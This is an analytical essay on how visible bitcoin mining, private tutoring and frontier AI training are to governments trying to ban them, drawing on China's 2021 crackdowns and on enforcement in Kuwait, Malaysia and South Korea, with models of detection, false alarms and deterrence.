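# How visible bitcoin mining, private tutoring and frontier AI training are to a state that wants to stop them

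## What a state must see before it can stop an activity

Bitcoin mining, private tutoring and the training of advanced AI models are very different activities, but a government may want to stop any of them. China's government moved against the first two in 2021. Both industries shrank within months, though parts of each survived in hiding. Proposals to limit AI training, by national law or by treaty, depend on someone being able to find out who is doing it and where.

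A bitcoin mining machine repeats one calculation. It combines a summary of recent transactions with a trial number and runs them through a hash function, a fixed procedure whose output nobody can predict without running it. If the output falls below a set target, the machine's owner may add the transactions to bitcoin's public ledger and collects new coins. If not, the machine changes the trial number and tries again, trillions of times a second. The winning number has no other use. Miners use electricity to make a larger share of the world's guesses. They measure their size by hashrate, the computing power that goes into mining, and analysts often report a country's hashrate as a share of the world total.

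Families in China bought private tutoring in school subjects for children who faced competitive exams. Zhong's *The Chinese Double Reduction Policy* describes a place at a good school as often the only way into a government post or a well-paid job. Education rose from 7.5% of household spending in 2013 to 9.5% in 2019. Families paid for a teacher's time, and a lesson needs only a table or a video call.

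Frontier training is the computation that produces the most capable AI models of its time. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, software gives the model a piece of text or a task, scores its output, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next output scores better. A frontier run repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips that exchange results over fast cables. The finished weights fit in a file that anyone with access can copy. Running the trained model to answer requests is a separate activity, called inference, that can use the same chips in the same building.

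### The bans of 2021 and what people infer from them

On 24 July 2021, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "double reduction" policy to reduce homework and off-campus tutoring. It took effect the same day, according to WilmerHale's *China Releases "Double Reduction" Policy in Education Sector* (2021). Caixin's *China Spells Out Sweeping Reforms to Turn After-School Tutors Into Nonprofits* (2021) reported that businesses teaching school subjects had to become nonprofits and could no longer raise money on public markets. Local authorities could not approve new businesses of this kind. The same rules applied to online and classroom lessons.

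China moved against mining in stages. After an order in May, several large mining businesses suspended or withdrew their Chinese operations, Fortune (2021) reported. On 24 September the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning body, published a notice that prohibited new mining projects, set a faster schedule for closing existing ones and barred power generators from supplying miners, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

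The visible results were large. New Oriental, the country's biggest tutoring company, lost 90% of its market value and laid off 60,000 people, by its founder's account in Zhong's article. World hashrate fell 38% in June 2021, and declared mining in mainland China dropped to effectively zero, as Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, found from data that mining pools shared with the University of Cambridge. (Press reports that May put China's share at 75%. That matches the peak Rauchs gives for September 2019. He takes the 38% fall as roughly the share that remained just before the crackdown.)

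Beijing's record of halting whole industries in a summer is weaker evidence that a state could halt AI than some people infer, for two reasons. The first is that a state may be less willing to halt AI. The Wire China counts online tutoring among the industries that Beijing banned out of existence or froze by fiat. Chinese planners had marked both after-school tutoring and energy-intensive projects for containment, while they wanted more semiconductors and other "hard tech", as Fortune explained in November 2021. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) places the bans in a "Crackdown Era" that ended in late 2022, after which Beijing loosened its rules on AI to promote growth. Beijing gave up tutoring companies without much regret, but it might hesitate to halt AI because it is paying to build that industry.

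The second weak point is detection, which would remain a problem even if states had the political will to act. China's bans on bitcoin mining and private tutoring were partial successes at best, because mining later returned and tutors moved into private homes. Whether these cases are a good or bad sign for stopping frontier AI training depends on where enforcement failed and whether enforcement against AI training would fail at the same point.

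### Three steps from a trace to a closed site

Every activity leaves signatures, measurable traces such as heat, power draw, a purchase record or an advertisement. To stop a hidden site an enforcer has to get through three steps. Somebody must notice a signature. Somebody must then recognise it as coming from the banned activity, and not from a lookalike, a lawful activity with a similar signature. Finally the enforcer must take some action that ends the activity. Writing *N* for the chance of noticing, *R* for the chance of recognising what has been noticed, and *E* for the chance that action then ends it:

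chance of stopping a site = *N* × *R* × *E*

China's 2021 crackdown on bitcoin mining shows the steps in order. Officials noticed a jump in electricity use by server farms and connected it with rising demand for coal, according to an unnamed participant in government meetings cited in Fortune's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown* (2021). Mining was harder to recognize, because a hall of mining machines looks like other halls of computers. According to China Justice Observer, the government told officials in its September notice to distinguish mining from cloud computing and big data, and it prohibited mining under the name of a data center. For the third step, the state could cut the power supply.

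Before the state could recognize banned tutoring, it had to define it. Five days after the ban, the Ministry of Education published a second notice to settle which lessons counted. Mathematics, physics and English were prohibited, while music and sport were permitted. An inspector who finds a teacher and a child at a table still has to learn what the lesson is about. Zhong reports that wealthy families hired live-in tutors who also worked as nannies, which makes even that hard to determine from outside.

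Because the chances multiply, a low chance at any one step makes the overall chance low. If all three are 0.9, the enforcer stops a given site 73% of the time. If recognition falls to 0.1 and the other two stay at 0.9, that drops to 8%. Perfect noticing would raise it only to 9%, so money spent on better sensors would be mostly wasted.

The formula is a way to organise evidence. Nobody has measured these chances for any of the three activities, and they also affect one another. For example, an operator who expects the police to act once they know will spend more on staying unnoticed. A government also can't judge whether it has succeeded from the chance per site alone. If ten sites each independently face the 73% chance of being stopped, the enforcer will stop about seven on average, but will stop all ten only about 4% of the time. Stopping seven is a good result if the aim is to save coal,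 but it may achieve almost nothing if one missed AI training run could do the harm that the ban exists to prevent.

### Why rare targets produce false alarms

A banned activity is harder to recognize the rarer it is among the things an enforcer has to search. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test on electricity data catches 95% of hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of all other customers. An enforcer runs it first on a million ordinary meters, 500 of which belong to hidden sites, and then on 5,000 very large power users, 20 of which are hidden sites.

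| | 1,000,000 meters | 5,000 very large users |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sites | 500 | 20 |
| Sites the test catches | 475 | 19 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 1 in 22 | more than 1 in 4 |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. Among ordinary meters, inspectors must visit more than 10,000 addresses, and 21 out of 22 visits will bother somebody who has done nothing wrong. Among very large users, they have 69 addresses to visit, which a small team could do in a few months. The results differ because hidden sites make up 0.05% of ordinary meters and 0.4% of very large users, and because there are far fewer very large users to test.

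An enforcer can improve the results in the first column by using a much more exact test or by running a second test on everyone the first one flagged. For half of the alarms to be real, a single test could wrongly flag only about one innocent customer in 2,100. Alternatively, if a second test had the same error rates as the original and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 451 real sites and 100 false alarms, but miss another 24 real sites. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though. A cold store or a lawful data center that looks like a mine on its electricity bill may also look like one in a thermal image, since both tests respond to the same power use.

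### Deterrence and legibility

The discussion so far covers enforcement against sites that already exist. Much enforcement works earlier, by deterring people from starting. The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and punishment* (1968) treats the chance of punishment as something a government buys by spending on police and courts. That chance depends on a chain like the one above, since somebody must discover the offence before anyone can catch and convict the offender.

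In the full text, which the National Bureau of Economic Research reprinted as Becker (1974), *p* stands for the probability of conviction and *f* for the punishment in money terms. A person who would gain *Y* from an offence weighs up

*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *U* is the value he places on an outcome. For somebody indifferent to risk this comes down to *Y* − *pf*. The product *pf* is the expected penalty, the chance of being caught times the fine, and the offence pays when *Y* − *pf* exceeds what the person could earn lawfully with the same time and money. Take a miner who would make 1 million yuan more than in any lawful business and faces a 5% chance of a 10 million yuan fine. The expected penalty is 500,000 yuan, and he mines. Triple the fine, or triple the chance of catching him, and he stops.

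The two changes deter this miner equally, but catching more people requires more spending on police and courts, whereas raising the fine costs the state almost nothing. Becker concluded that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would combine a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous penalty. A state that detects few offenders could then compensate with severe penalties. This may not work in practice, since no court can collect more than the offender owns. Becker also quotes a judge's view that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment", and he notes that estimates for seven kinds of serious crime in the United States usually supported it. In his model, this means that offenders, on balance, like risk. China's planners both looked harder for mining and threatened the entities they caught with punitive electricity prices, as Forkast reported.

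Becker assumes that the state knows what an offence looks like and where to send its police. The political scientist James Scott asked how states come to know such things. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott writes that "legibility is a condition of manipulation". Before officials can tax, conscript or police, he argues, they need units that they can identify, count and monitor, and deeper interventions require more legibility. States often have to create these units, and his examples include permanent surnames and land registers.

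He describes how British officials in colonial Malaya favoured large rubber estates over smallholders, at some cost to the colony's economy, even though the smallholders could undersell the estates. Part of the reason was that estates were far easier to tax and supervise than many small growers whose land and output the officials could not see. New Oriental, a large tutoring company, was similarly easy to supervise, while a graduate who teaches algebra in a client's kitchen is as hard to see as a smallholder. Chinese officials had tried to make tutoring easier to monitor before they banned it. In 2018 the Ministry of Education demanded that tutoring companies register and match their teaching to the public schools' curriculum, but Zhong writes that compliance was weak.

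The obvious unit for AI is the chip. Analysts add up chips of different kinds in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor. A law or treaty can then set a compute threshold, an amount of computation or a size of cluster above which its rules apply. Undeclared compute means chips or data centers that their owner was required to report to an authority but did not. All three terms depend on someone having already identified and measured some of the hardware, but a hidden project by definition uses hardware that nobody has identified.

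### Seeing a firm and seeing the activity

A government can control a company without detecting anything, because a company has a registered name, bank accounts and perhaps a stock listing. Beijing did not have to search for Ant Group, a financial technology company, to block its stock market debut, or for the ride-hailing company DiDi to open an investigation that ended in fines of $1.2 billion. The 2021 bans took effect quickly in good part because the largest targets were also on public record. But when a firm closes, its teachers can still teach and its machines can still run, so officials can easily mistake the end of the firm for the end of the activity. Cambridge's figure of zero for China counted declared mining, and it relied on internet addresses that miners can disguise, a weakness that Fortune (2021) pointed out at the time.

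How much an enforcer can see also depends on whose territory the activity is in. A government at home can order a power company to hand over its customers' bills, send inspectors into a building, read bank records, pay informants and jail people. A government checking on a rival has satellite pictures, trade data, spies, defectors and whatever inspections the rival has agreed to. It may notice a large new building quickly, but recognizing the activity inside is harder, because a photograph of the roof and cooling equipment does not show what the chips are computing. The last step, stopping the activity, also works differently. A foreign government cannot simply switch off the power; it has to persuade, impose sanctions, sabotage or attack. No court can impose Becker's fine, and the operator of the hidden site may be the rival government itself. Under a treaty on AI, each government would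 police its own companies and check that the other governments were policing theirs.

Even within its own borders, a central government relies partly on local officials to report what they see. Those officials may prefer not to look, because a mine or a data center brings revenue to the place that hosts it. The NDRC's notice made preventing new mining projects a criterion for judging how well local governments save energy. Its spokesperson, Meng Wei, later announced that the crackdown would focus on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned entities that mined. Beijing would hardly have needed either measure if local officials had been reporting the mining they saw.

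## Bitcoin mining and the search for its electricity use

An official who wants to find bitcoin mines will usually start with electricity. A mine draws nearly the same power every hour of the year, while other customers' demand rises and falls with the hour and the season. Mines run constantly because each machine earns money in proportion to the number of guesses it makes. A machine left idle for eight hours a night loses a third of its income and goes out of date just as fast.

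### What a mine looks like on a meter

A modern mining machine draws a little over 3 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. Crypto Valley Journal's *China bans yuan stablecoins and RWA tokenization in new crypto regulation* (2026) reports that a raid in Xinjiang, in China's far west, took 400,000 machines and 1.3 gigawatts of demand offline in January 2026. That works out at 3.25 kilowatts a machine. Before any extra power for cooling, mines of different sizes would then use:

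| | Steady draw | Use in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 3.25 kW | 2,340 kWh |
| Five machines in a home | 16 kW | 11,700 kWh |
| A farm of 10,000 machines | 32,500 kW | 23.4 million kWh |

How much a mine stands out depends on how much electricity its neighbours use. In Al-Wafrah, a district in the far south of Kuwait, an ordinary house used about 5,000 kilowatt-hours in March 2025. One mining machine would have raised that by almost half, but so could a large family running more air conditioning. Five machines would have more than tripled the house's use. A farm of 10,000 would have drawn nearly as much as the whole district did after the authorities had removed its miners.

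Kuwait's electricity ministry found those miners by comparing smart-meter readings with typical household use, according to The Times Kuwait's *MEW cuts power supply to crypto mining homes, amid legal crackdown*. About 100 homes had extremely high consumption. Arab Times' *100 homes in Al Wafra caught using power for crypto mining* reported that some used more than 100,000 kilowatt-hours in March, roughly 20 times as much as nearby houses. Using that much in a month requires a constant 134 kilowatts, enough to run about 41 machines. The ministry also found that consumption didn't vary normally between day and night or between seasons, an official said in Gulf News' *Kuwait vows legal action against power overuse*. This helps distinguish miners from very large villas, which also consume a lot of electricity but use less on cool nights.

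The ministry cut off power to the homes it had confirmed were mining, and the interior ministry led raids. Load on the area's main transformer stations fell from 85 megawatts to 36, even though the weather was getting hotter, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025). Reuters' *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025) gives a similar fall of 55% in the district's energy consumption. But a hundred houses using 100,000 kilowatt-hours a month would together draw only about 13 megawatts, much less than the 49-megawatt drop. Some houses may have used far more than that, or other miners may have switched off before an inspector reached them.

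### How China closed the large mines and searched for the small ones

China's large mines were easier to reach because most were in two provinces. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that Xinjiang had 55.1% of the country's mining at the start of the 2020 rainy season and Sichuan had 14.9%. During the rains Sichuan's share rose to 61.1% and Xinjiang's fell to 9.6%, because miners moved their machines south each year for cheap hydropower. In both seasons the two provinces together held about 70%. So when the central government's Financial Stability and Development Committee turned against mining in 2021, two provincial governments could end most of it.

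Officials hardly needed to search for a farm of 10,000 machines. A power company had to connect such a site and bill it every month, and could disconnect it. The shutdowns soon reduced the worldwide rate of guessing, which anyone can estimate from how often miners find winning numbers. It fell to a low of 57 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 57 billion billion guesses per second, on 27 June 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

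Smaller mines were harder to find. From that summer, according to The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021), the state electricity utility looked for abnormal consumption among homes and businesses, while officials and state-owned internet providers looked for connections to mining pools. A pool combines the guesses of many miners and divides the coins in proportion to their work. A small miner working alone might wait years to find a winning number, so nearly all of them join a pool, and their machines have to stay in contact with its servers. The authorities knew the internet addresses of the big pools, so a provider could list the customers who connected to them, phone those customers and send staff to check. Miners described such calls and visits in chat groups.

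In October 2021 Jiangsu, a coastal province then short of electricity, announced it had found more than 4,500 internet addresses with apparent links to mining. Together they used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 58 kilowatt-hours per address, or a continuous 2.4 kilowatts, which is less than one modern bitcoin machine uses. Many small miners then used graphics cards, chips made for video games, to mine ether, another cryptocurrency. If most of the addresses were close to the average, a meter test for homes using 20 times as much as their neighbours would have missed nearly all of them.

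Tracing addresses also helps rule out false alarms, because a cold store that uses as much electricity as a mine has no reason to connect to a mining pool. It can also find people who mine with electricity that someone else pays for. In Jiangsu, 21% of the addresses were in government agencies, public schools and enterprises, where the people running the machines probably weren't paying for the power.

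Miners responded by disguising their connections, running for fewer hours or moving into factories that already used a lot of electricity. Each method has drawbacks. A miner who runs half the time loses half his income. One who shares a factory's supply depends on people who could report him, and a miner told The Block that such deals relied heavily on trust for that reason.

### Why Cambridge counted no mining in China

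Cambridge's figure of zero for mainland China in July and August 2021 also came from the pools. A pool sees the internet address of each machine that connects to it, and the address usually shows which country the machine is in. Four pools, BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry, gave Cambridge their totals by location. These pools had about 37% of the network's computing power, so the country shares are right only if the rest was spread around the world in roughly the same way.

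In this series, China's share had already fallen from its 2019 peak to 46% by April 2021. It was zero in July and August, then 22.3% in September. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Appears to Have Survived Ban in China* (2022) reported that it stayed near 20% for the rest of the year, and in January 2022 it was 21.1%.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance did not believe that an industry could come back that fast. The September share amounted to 30 EH/s, and miners would have needed time to find or build hidden sites for so many machines. The Centre's August and September shares also imply that the world total grew by about 16 EH/s. If China gained 30, the rest of the world must have lost about 14, and it's hard to see why miners would have shipped machines into a country that had just banned them. More likely, the machines had been in China all along and had been recorded elsewhere.

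Some of them may have appeared in Ireland and Germany. In August those two countries together had 9.2% of world hashrate, about 11 EH/s, though Rauchs knew of little or no evidence that mining had grown there. He suspected that miners were sending their traffic through Irish and German servers. This detour costs miners money because it delays their winning numbers, and a number that reaches the network after another miner's earns nothing. The Cambridge researchers concluded that many Chinese miners had hidden behind foreign servers just after the ban and switched to nearer ones inside China once they felt safer, so the map showed them in China again.

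The shutdown in June was still real. The world total fell 38%, and disguising a machine's location doesn't lower that total, because the machine counts towards it for as long as it keeps guessing. Both findings can be true if most Chinese mines stopped in June and some restarted within weeks behind foreign addresses.

### Where the machines went

Much of the industry left China. According to Rauchs's figures, between April and August 2021 the United States' share of world hashrate rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%. Most of the rise in these shares would have occurred even if China's machines had shut down and none had moved abroad. Removing China's 46% from the April figures raises the American share to 31% and Kazakhstan's to 15%.

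The world's total hashrate is better evidence that machines moved. By 21 December it had recovered to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban. New machines and restarted Chinese mines account for part of the recovery, but the ban did little lasting damage to mining worldwide.

Kazakhstan soon had a problem similar to China's. Its hashrate peaked in October 2021. Repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners to stop temporarily. The government raised taxes on mining and began to act against unregistered miners. By January 2022 the country's share of global hashrate had fallen to 13.2%.

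### Mining's return to China

The most regular recent estimates come from Luxor, a company that sells services to miners and publishes the estimates on its data site, Hashrate Index. Luxor combines data from pools with data on trade in mining machines and the spread of the software that runs them (Hashrate Index, *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). Luxor put China at 14.1% of world hashrate, or about 145 EH/s, in the last quarter of 2025. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) gives 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s, for the third quarter of 2026. China ranks third in both, behind the United States and Russia.

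These shares are well below the 46% of April 2021, but the network has grown about fivefold since then. China's 46% can't have been much more than 90 EH/s, so on Luxor's figures more computing power is mining bitcoin in China now than before the ban. Newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity, so power use has grown much less than hashrate and may even have fallen.

The head of research at CryptoQuant, another data firm, gave Reuters a higher estimate than Luxor's in November 2025, saying that China had 15% to 20% of the world's mining capacity. At 20%, China would have about 60 EH/s more than Luxor estimated, a difference larger than all the mining in Paraguay, the fourth-ranked country. A foreign government checking on China's ban would have to rely on estimates like these, and couldn't use them to find a particular building. It could also look at sales of mining machines.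 Canaan, the second-largest maker, got 2.8% of its revenue from China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. Buyers may have sent some of those machines abroad, but such a steep rise is hard to explain without mining inside China.

Enforcement seems to have picked up again since late 2025. TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) relayed rumours of police raids in Xinjiang that October, and the reported raid on 400,000 machines followed in January. The figure of 400,000 may be too high. Even at 100 trillion guesses a second each, about half the speed of a new machine, that many machines would have supplied 40 EH/s, but Luxor's estimate for all of China fell by only 25 EH/s between the last quarter of 2025 and March 2026. Alternatively, many machines may have restarted elsewhere, or the estimate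 may be too coarse to register a raid. Still, China's figure fell 17% while the world total fell about 2%, so the cause was probably specific to China. Philpot attributes the decline to enforcement in Xinjiang.

On 6 February 2026 the central bank and seven other authorities issued a new notice on virtual currencies. U.Today's *China Enacts Fresh Crypto Crackdown* (2026) reports that it puts the National Development and Reform Commission in charge of controlling mining. According to Fakti.bg's *Китай потвърди забраната за транзакции и добив на криптовалути* (2026), regional governments are responsible for any revival of mining and must close every existing farm and allow no new ones, and nobody in China may make mining machines. Most of this repeats the rules of 2021. A few months earlier Liu Honglin, founder of a Chinese law firm, had told Reuters he expected the government to loosen its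 policy gradually because "you simply cannot stop such activities completely".

### Who gains and who loses from a mine

The company that owns the electricity meters has the best evidence of mining, but its incentive to use that evidence depends on who pays for the power. Kuwait's government sells electricity to private homes for 2 fils a kilowatt-hour, so a house that used 100,000 kilowatt-hours in a month owed about 200 dinars, or $650. The ministry expected to save 15 million dinars a year from the fall in Al-Wafrah's load. If the fall lasted all year, that implies a production cost of about 35 fils a kilowatt-hour. At that cost, the state was losing around 33 fils on every kilowatt-hour it sold to a miner, which gave it good reason to look for miners.

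In Malaysia the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, loses even more on each unit of electricity, because miners there often steal it. Between 2020 and August 2025 the utility lost RM4.57 billion, more than $1 billion, to 13,827 premises that mined with illegal electricity, according to *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* (Eng, 2025). It responded by creating a database of suspect premises and their owners or tenants, and by installing more meters.

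In parts of China, power companies can make money by selling spare electricity to bitcoin mines. Xinjiang has plentiful electricity that it cannot send to other provinces, Coinspeaker notes, and private miners there told Reuters that they had started work in late 2024. Local governments gain business too, and lose only if Beijing finds out and holds them responsible. Jiangsu had the opposite incentive. It announced the 4,500 addresses it had found during a power shortage, when every mine it closed freed electricity for other users.

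A government can also mine bitcoin itself. Venezuela repeated its total ban on mining in May 2026, yet Philpot estimates that the country's hashrate rose by 20% between March and June. A specialist he cites says that the state runs the great majority of Venezuela's mining, on power that the grid cannot otherwise use, and aims its raids at private miners on the household grid.

### Which mines the search finds

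Outside China, the mines that utilities and police find are often a few dozen machines in a house or shop. Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about 25 machines a raid. Kommersant's *Ущерб от майнинга в СКФО в 2025 году превысил 1 млрд рублей* (2026) reports that the regional grid company in Russia's North Caucasus found 128 illegal farms in 2025, up from 55 a year earlier, and that the 128 had stolen 141.7 million kilowatt-hours. If each farm ran all year, the average was about 39 machines, close to the 41 that would explain a large bill in Al-Wafrah.

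A miner who bypasses his meter will not show up in a search of customers' bills, so Malaysia puts a second meter on the local transformer. The utility can compare the power that leaves the transformer with the total that the customers' meters record, and a large gap suggests that somebody on that line is stealing. Inspectors then use drones and hand-held thermal devices to find the building that gives off too much heat. In Malay Mail's *Surge in power theft cases reflects better tech, not more crime* (2026), the deputy prime minister, Fadillah Yusof, credits better meters for a rise in detected thefts from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025. But those cases, which involved customers with smart meters, cost an average of only RM8,000 each, compared with about RM330,000 for each of the mining premises. Most were probably ordinary theft, so the rise is weak evidence of how many miners the meters catch.

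Finding mines has not ended mining in Malaysia. A deputy minister put the annual loss at RM700 million in Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026), not far below the average of about RM800 million for 2020 to 2025. The 3,049 raids led to 629 arrests, about one for every five. Miners often rent the premises, and if the electricity account is in the landlord's name, the landlord can end up with the bill. In Becker's terms, the expected penalty for many miners is the loss of some machines.

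A single machine in a home is much harder to find from its power use, because the home just appears to be a somewhat larger household. Tracing the machine's connection to a mining pool works better, unless the owner has disguised it. A mine inside a busy factory is also hard to recognise on a meter, because the factory already used a lot of electricity. A mine with its own source of electricity has no grid meter. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance lists off-grid power and small, scattered sites among the main ways Chinese miners stayed hidden.

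Small sites probably don't account for most of the mining in China today. If every machine there were new and made 200 trillion guesses a second, Luxor's 115 EH/s would take 575,000 machines and about 1.9 gigawatts of power. That would fill 14,000 houses like the largest users in Al-Wafrah, or 58 farms of 10,000 machines. Older machines would raise both numbers. South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) reports, citing miners and industry data, that cheap power and a boom in data centers in energy-rich provinces have drawn companies as well as individuals. A mine can pass for a new data center, since both run computers day and night. But a grid company can't supply 30 megawatts to a building without knowing the building exists, and an inspector who walks in can tell mining machines, which do nothing else, from ordinary servers. The most likely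 explanation for the survival of large mines in Xinjiang is that people nearby knew about them and had little reason to report them.

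## Private tutoring and the limits of inspecting homes

A bitcoin mine adds to a power company's records for every hour it runs. A lesson in algebra uses no more electricity than homework does. An official who wants to find banned tutoring therefore has to look for the business around the lesson. A company leaves many traces, and a tutor who visits a pupil at home leaves almost none:

| | Tutoring company | One tutor in a pupil's home |
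|---|---|---|
| Premises | Classrooms with a sign on the street | The family's flat |
| Licence | On an official register | None |
| Finding pupils | Advertisements, an app listing | A recommendation from another parent |
| Payment | Months of fees in advance, through a bank | Cash after each lesson |
| Accounts | Annual reports, if it has shareholders | None |

Most of the double reduction rules work only on companies. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules for businesses that teach school subjects to grades 1 to 9, roughly ages 6 to 15. These companies could not advertise, teach at weekends or in school holidays, or hold classes after 8:30 on weekday evenings. They could take no more than three months' fees, or 5,000 yuan, in advance, and regulators could check their bank accounts for violations.

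In early 2022 the government was supervising 13 billion yuan of prepaid tutoring fees (Asia News Network, 2022), or about 1.3 million yuan for each institution still operating. In March 2025 the education ministry also told tutoring businesses to connect directly to a national platform, according to *China strengthens oversight of off-campus educational bodies* (Zhao, 2025). These measures don't reach a tutor who takes cash after each lesson, because there are no prepaid fees to supervise and nothing to connect to the platform.

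Even in a licensed classroom, an inspector has to judge what the teacher is teaching. Six weeks before the ban, Gao Hang wrote in a policy brief for the National Office for Education Sciences Planning (全国教育科学规划领导小组办公室, 2021) that most front-line inspectors didn't know enough about teaching to tell whether a company was keeping to the school curriculum. Recent penalties against New Oriental and its competitors had rarely concerned lesson content. Gao proposed that companies record sound and video of every lesson and that software check the recordings. This would have made companies more legible, in Scott's sense, but it wouldn't have helped officials find tutors they didn't know about.

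### The collapse of the visible industry

The rules worked well on companies, according to the ministry's own count. *Number of tutoring institutions plummets* (Zou, 2022) reported on 1 March 2022 that the number of institutions teaching school subjects had fallen from 124,000 to 9,728 in classrooms and from 263 to 34 online. All 25 listed tutoring companies had stopped teaching school subjects to primary and middle school pupils.

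Foreigners, including other governments checking on China's ban, could have followed much of this from published accounts. TAL Education, a large company listed in New York, reported that its revenue fell by 76.8% in the financial year after it stopped teaching these subjects to grades 1 to 9. They would have learned nothing from that report about lessons in flats.

An institution can also leave the ministry's count without closing. *New rules ease burden on school students* (Zou, 2022) reports that by late December 2021, 491 of the original 765 institutions in Nantong, a city in Jiangsu, had closed, 271 had switched to something else, and three still taught school subjects. So more than a third were still in business in some form, perhaps in the same rooms and with some of the same teachers.

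Some businesses that switched kept teaching much the same material. A late 2024 Reuters report in the Taipei Times found that tutoring companies commonly sold mathematics as "logical thinking". The owner of an English school in Zhejiang laid off 60% of her staff, then offered science courses taught in English without calling them English classes.

Legal tutoring for older pupils also makes illegal tutoring harder to spot. Most of the restrictions do not apply to the last three years of school, and in March 2025 more than 6,000 institutions still taught that age group, over 2,000 of them for profit. A lesson on equations for 16-year-olds looks much like one for 14-year-olds, so an inspector would have to check the pupils' ages to know which was lawful.

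The closures also put many teachers out of work. The three largest companies had employed more than 170,000 people, and online job advertisements in the industry fell by 89% within four months of the ban. *Hidden and Variable Subject-based Tutoring in the Context of "Double Reduction"* (2024), an article in a Chinese education journal, lists these teachers' need to earn a living among the causes of hidden tutoring. Officials could hold down prices only at the businesses they could see. The average fee at the remaining institutions fell by 40%, while a mother in Shanghai told Reuters that a private tutor could cost up to 800 yuan a class.

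### Why satisfied customers do not complain

A banned lesson, unlike a burglary, has no victim to report it. The parent wants the child to do well in exams, the tutor wants the fee, and both would lose if either reported the lesson. Gao wrote that officials found violations through inspections, street patrols and complaints. Parents and pupils mostly complained when they had lost money or had some other dispute with a company, so complaints revealed only a small share of violations.

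People do complain about lessons they never wanted. By 30 August 2021 the ministry had received more than 8,000 reports from parents and children, according to *After School Tutoring Persists Despite "Double-Reduction" Policy*, a student magazine article by Nguyen and Feng. In October 2023 a pupil in Shanxi called the local education authority more than ten times in an hour because his school was holding extra classes during a national holiday. Officials stopped the classes at once. The article also mentions teachers who forced their own pupils to take extra lessons, most of whom lost their jobs or had to return the money.

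The number of people who know about a lesson also matters. If each family has the same small chance *q* of reporting it, and *n* families decide independently, then

chance that somebody reports it = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose *q* is 2% a year, an invented figure. A tutor with one pupil then has a 2% chance of being reported in a year. The chance is 45% for a class of 30 and 99.8% for a centre with 300 pupils. Employees who fall out with the owner would raise the chance further, and insiders matter at AI companies for the same reason. The real figures are probably lower, because families who seek out hidden lessons have reasons to keep quiet, but the chance still rises steeply with size.

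Teaching pupils one at a time therefore protects a tutor, but one who used to teach classes of 30 now reaches one-thirtieth as many children in an hour. Unless the family pays 30 times as much as it did for the class, he also earns less from the lesson. So a ban that drives all tutoring into flats could greatly reduce the number of children who are tutored, even if the state detects none of the remaining lessons.

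### The search for hidden lessons

Local governments used inspections, undercover visits, blacklists and public naming of offenders. In Shanghai's Putuo district, the education bureau added hidden tutoring to the work of neighbourhood patrols, which divide the district into small areas and check each one. In a reply to two local delegates, the bureau promised joint sweeps during school and public holidays, closer checks on places and people with a record of violations, and regular checks on advertising and fees (普陀区教育局, 2023).

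Such patrols can find a classroom with drawn curtains, and one mother told Reuters that tutoring schools closed their curtains early in the ban. But patrols have little chance of finding a lesson in a home. Suppose one flat in a hundred hosts a two-hour lesson each week, during the 40 hours when children are free. An inspector who knocked on random doors during those hours would interrupt a lesson about once in 2,000 visits. He would then have to show that the visitor was a paid tutor teaching mathematics. A tutor can hide the evidence by closing the book, whereas a miner's machines are still running when the inspector returns the next day.

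The central government pressed local officials to search harder. A guideline by twelve government departments aimed to curb hidden tutoring by June 2024. About two years into the policy, the State Council's education supervision office also announced surprise inspections in cities and counties with slow progress and too many complaints, and said it would name them publicly, according to China Daily's *Doubling down on double reduction*. A city where families were satisfied and tutors were discreet would produce few complaints and might not be inspected. The threat of publicity also gives local officials a reason to discourage complaints, which are one of the central government's few sources of information.

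In January 2024 the ministry still listed disguised classes in school subjects among the problems to solve (Zhao, 2024, *Gains made in reducing school stress*). Enforcement then eased. Industry figures told Reuters later that year that officials were tacitly allowing tutoring businesses to grow, although the rules against teaching school subjects for profit remained.

### Curfews and paid informants in South Korea

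South Korea had banned private tutoring four decades earlier, in 1980, but its Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2000. The country introduced a curfew on tutoring organisations in 2006, as Liu and colleagues note, and authorities later paid informants who reported violations.

Inspectors can recognise a breach of a curfew more easily than a breach of a ban on teaching a subject. To enforce a ban on mathematics lessons, an inspector has to find out what the teacher is teaching. Under a curfew, such as China's rule that classes must end by 8:30 p.m., he only has to check whether a class is still running.

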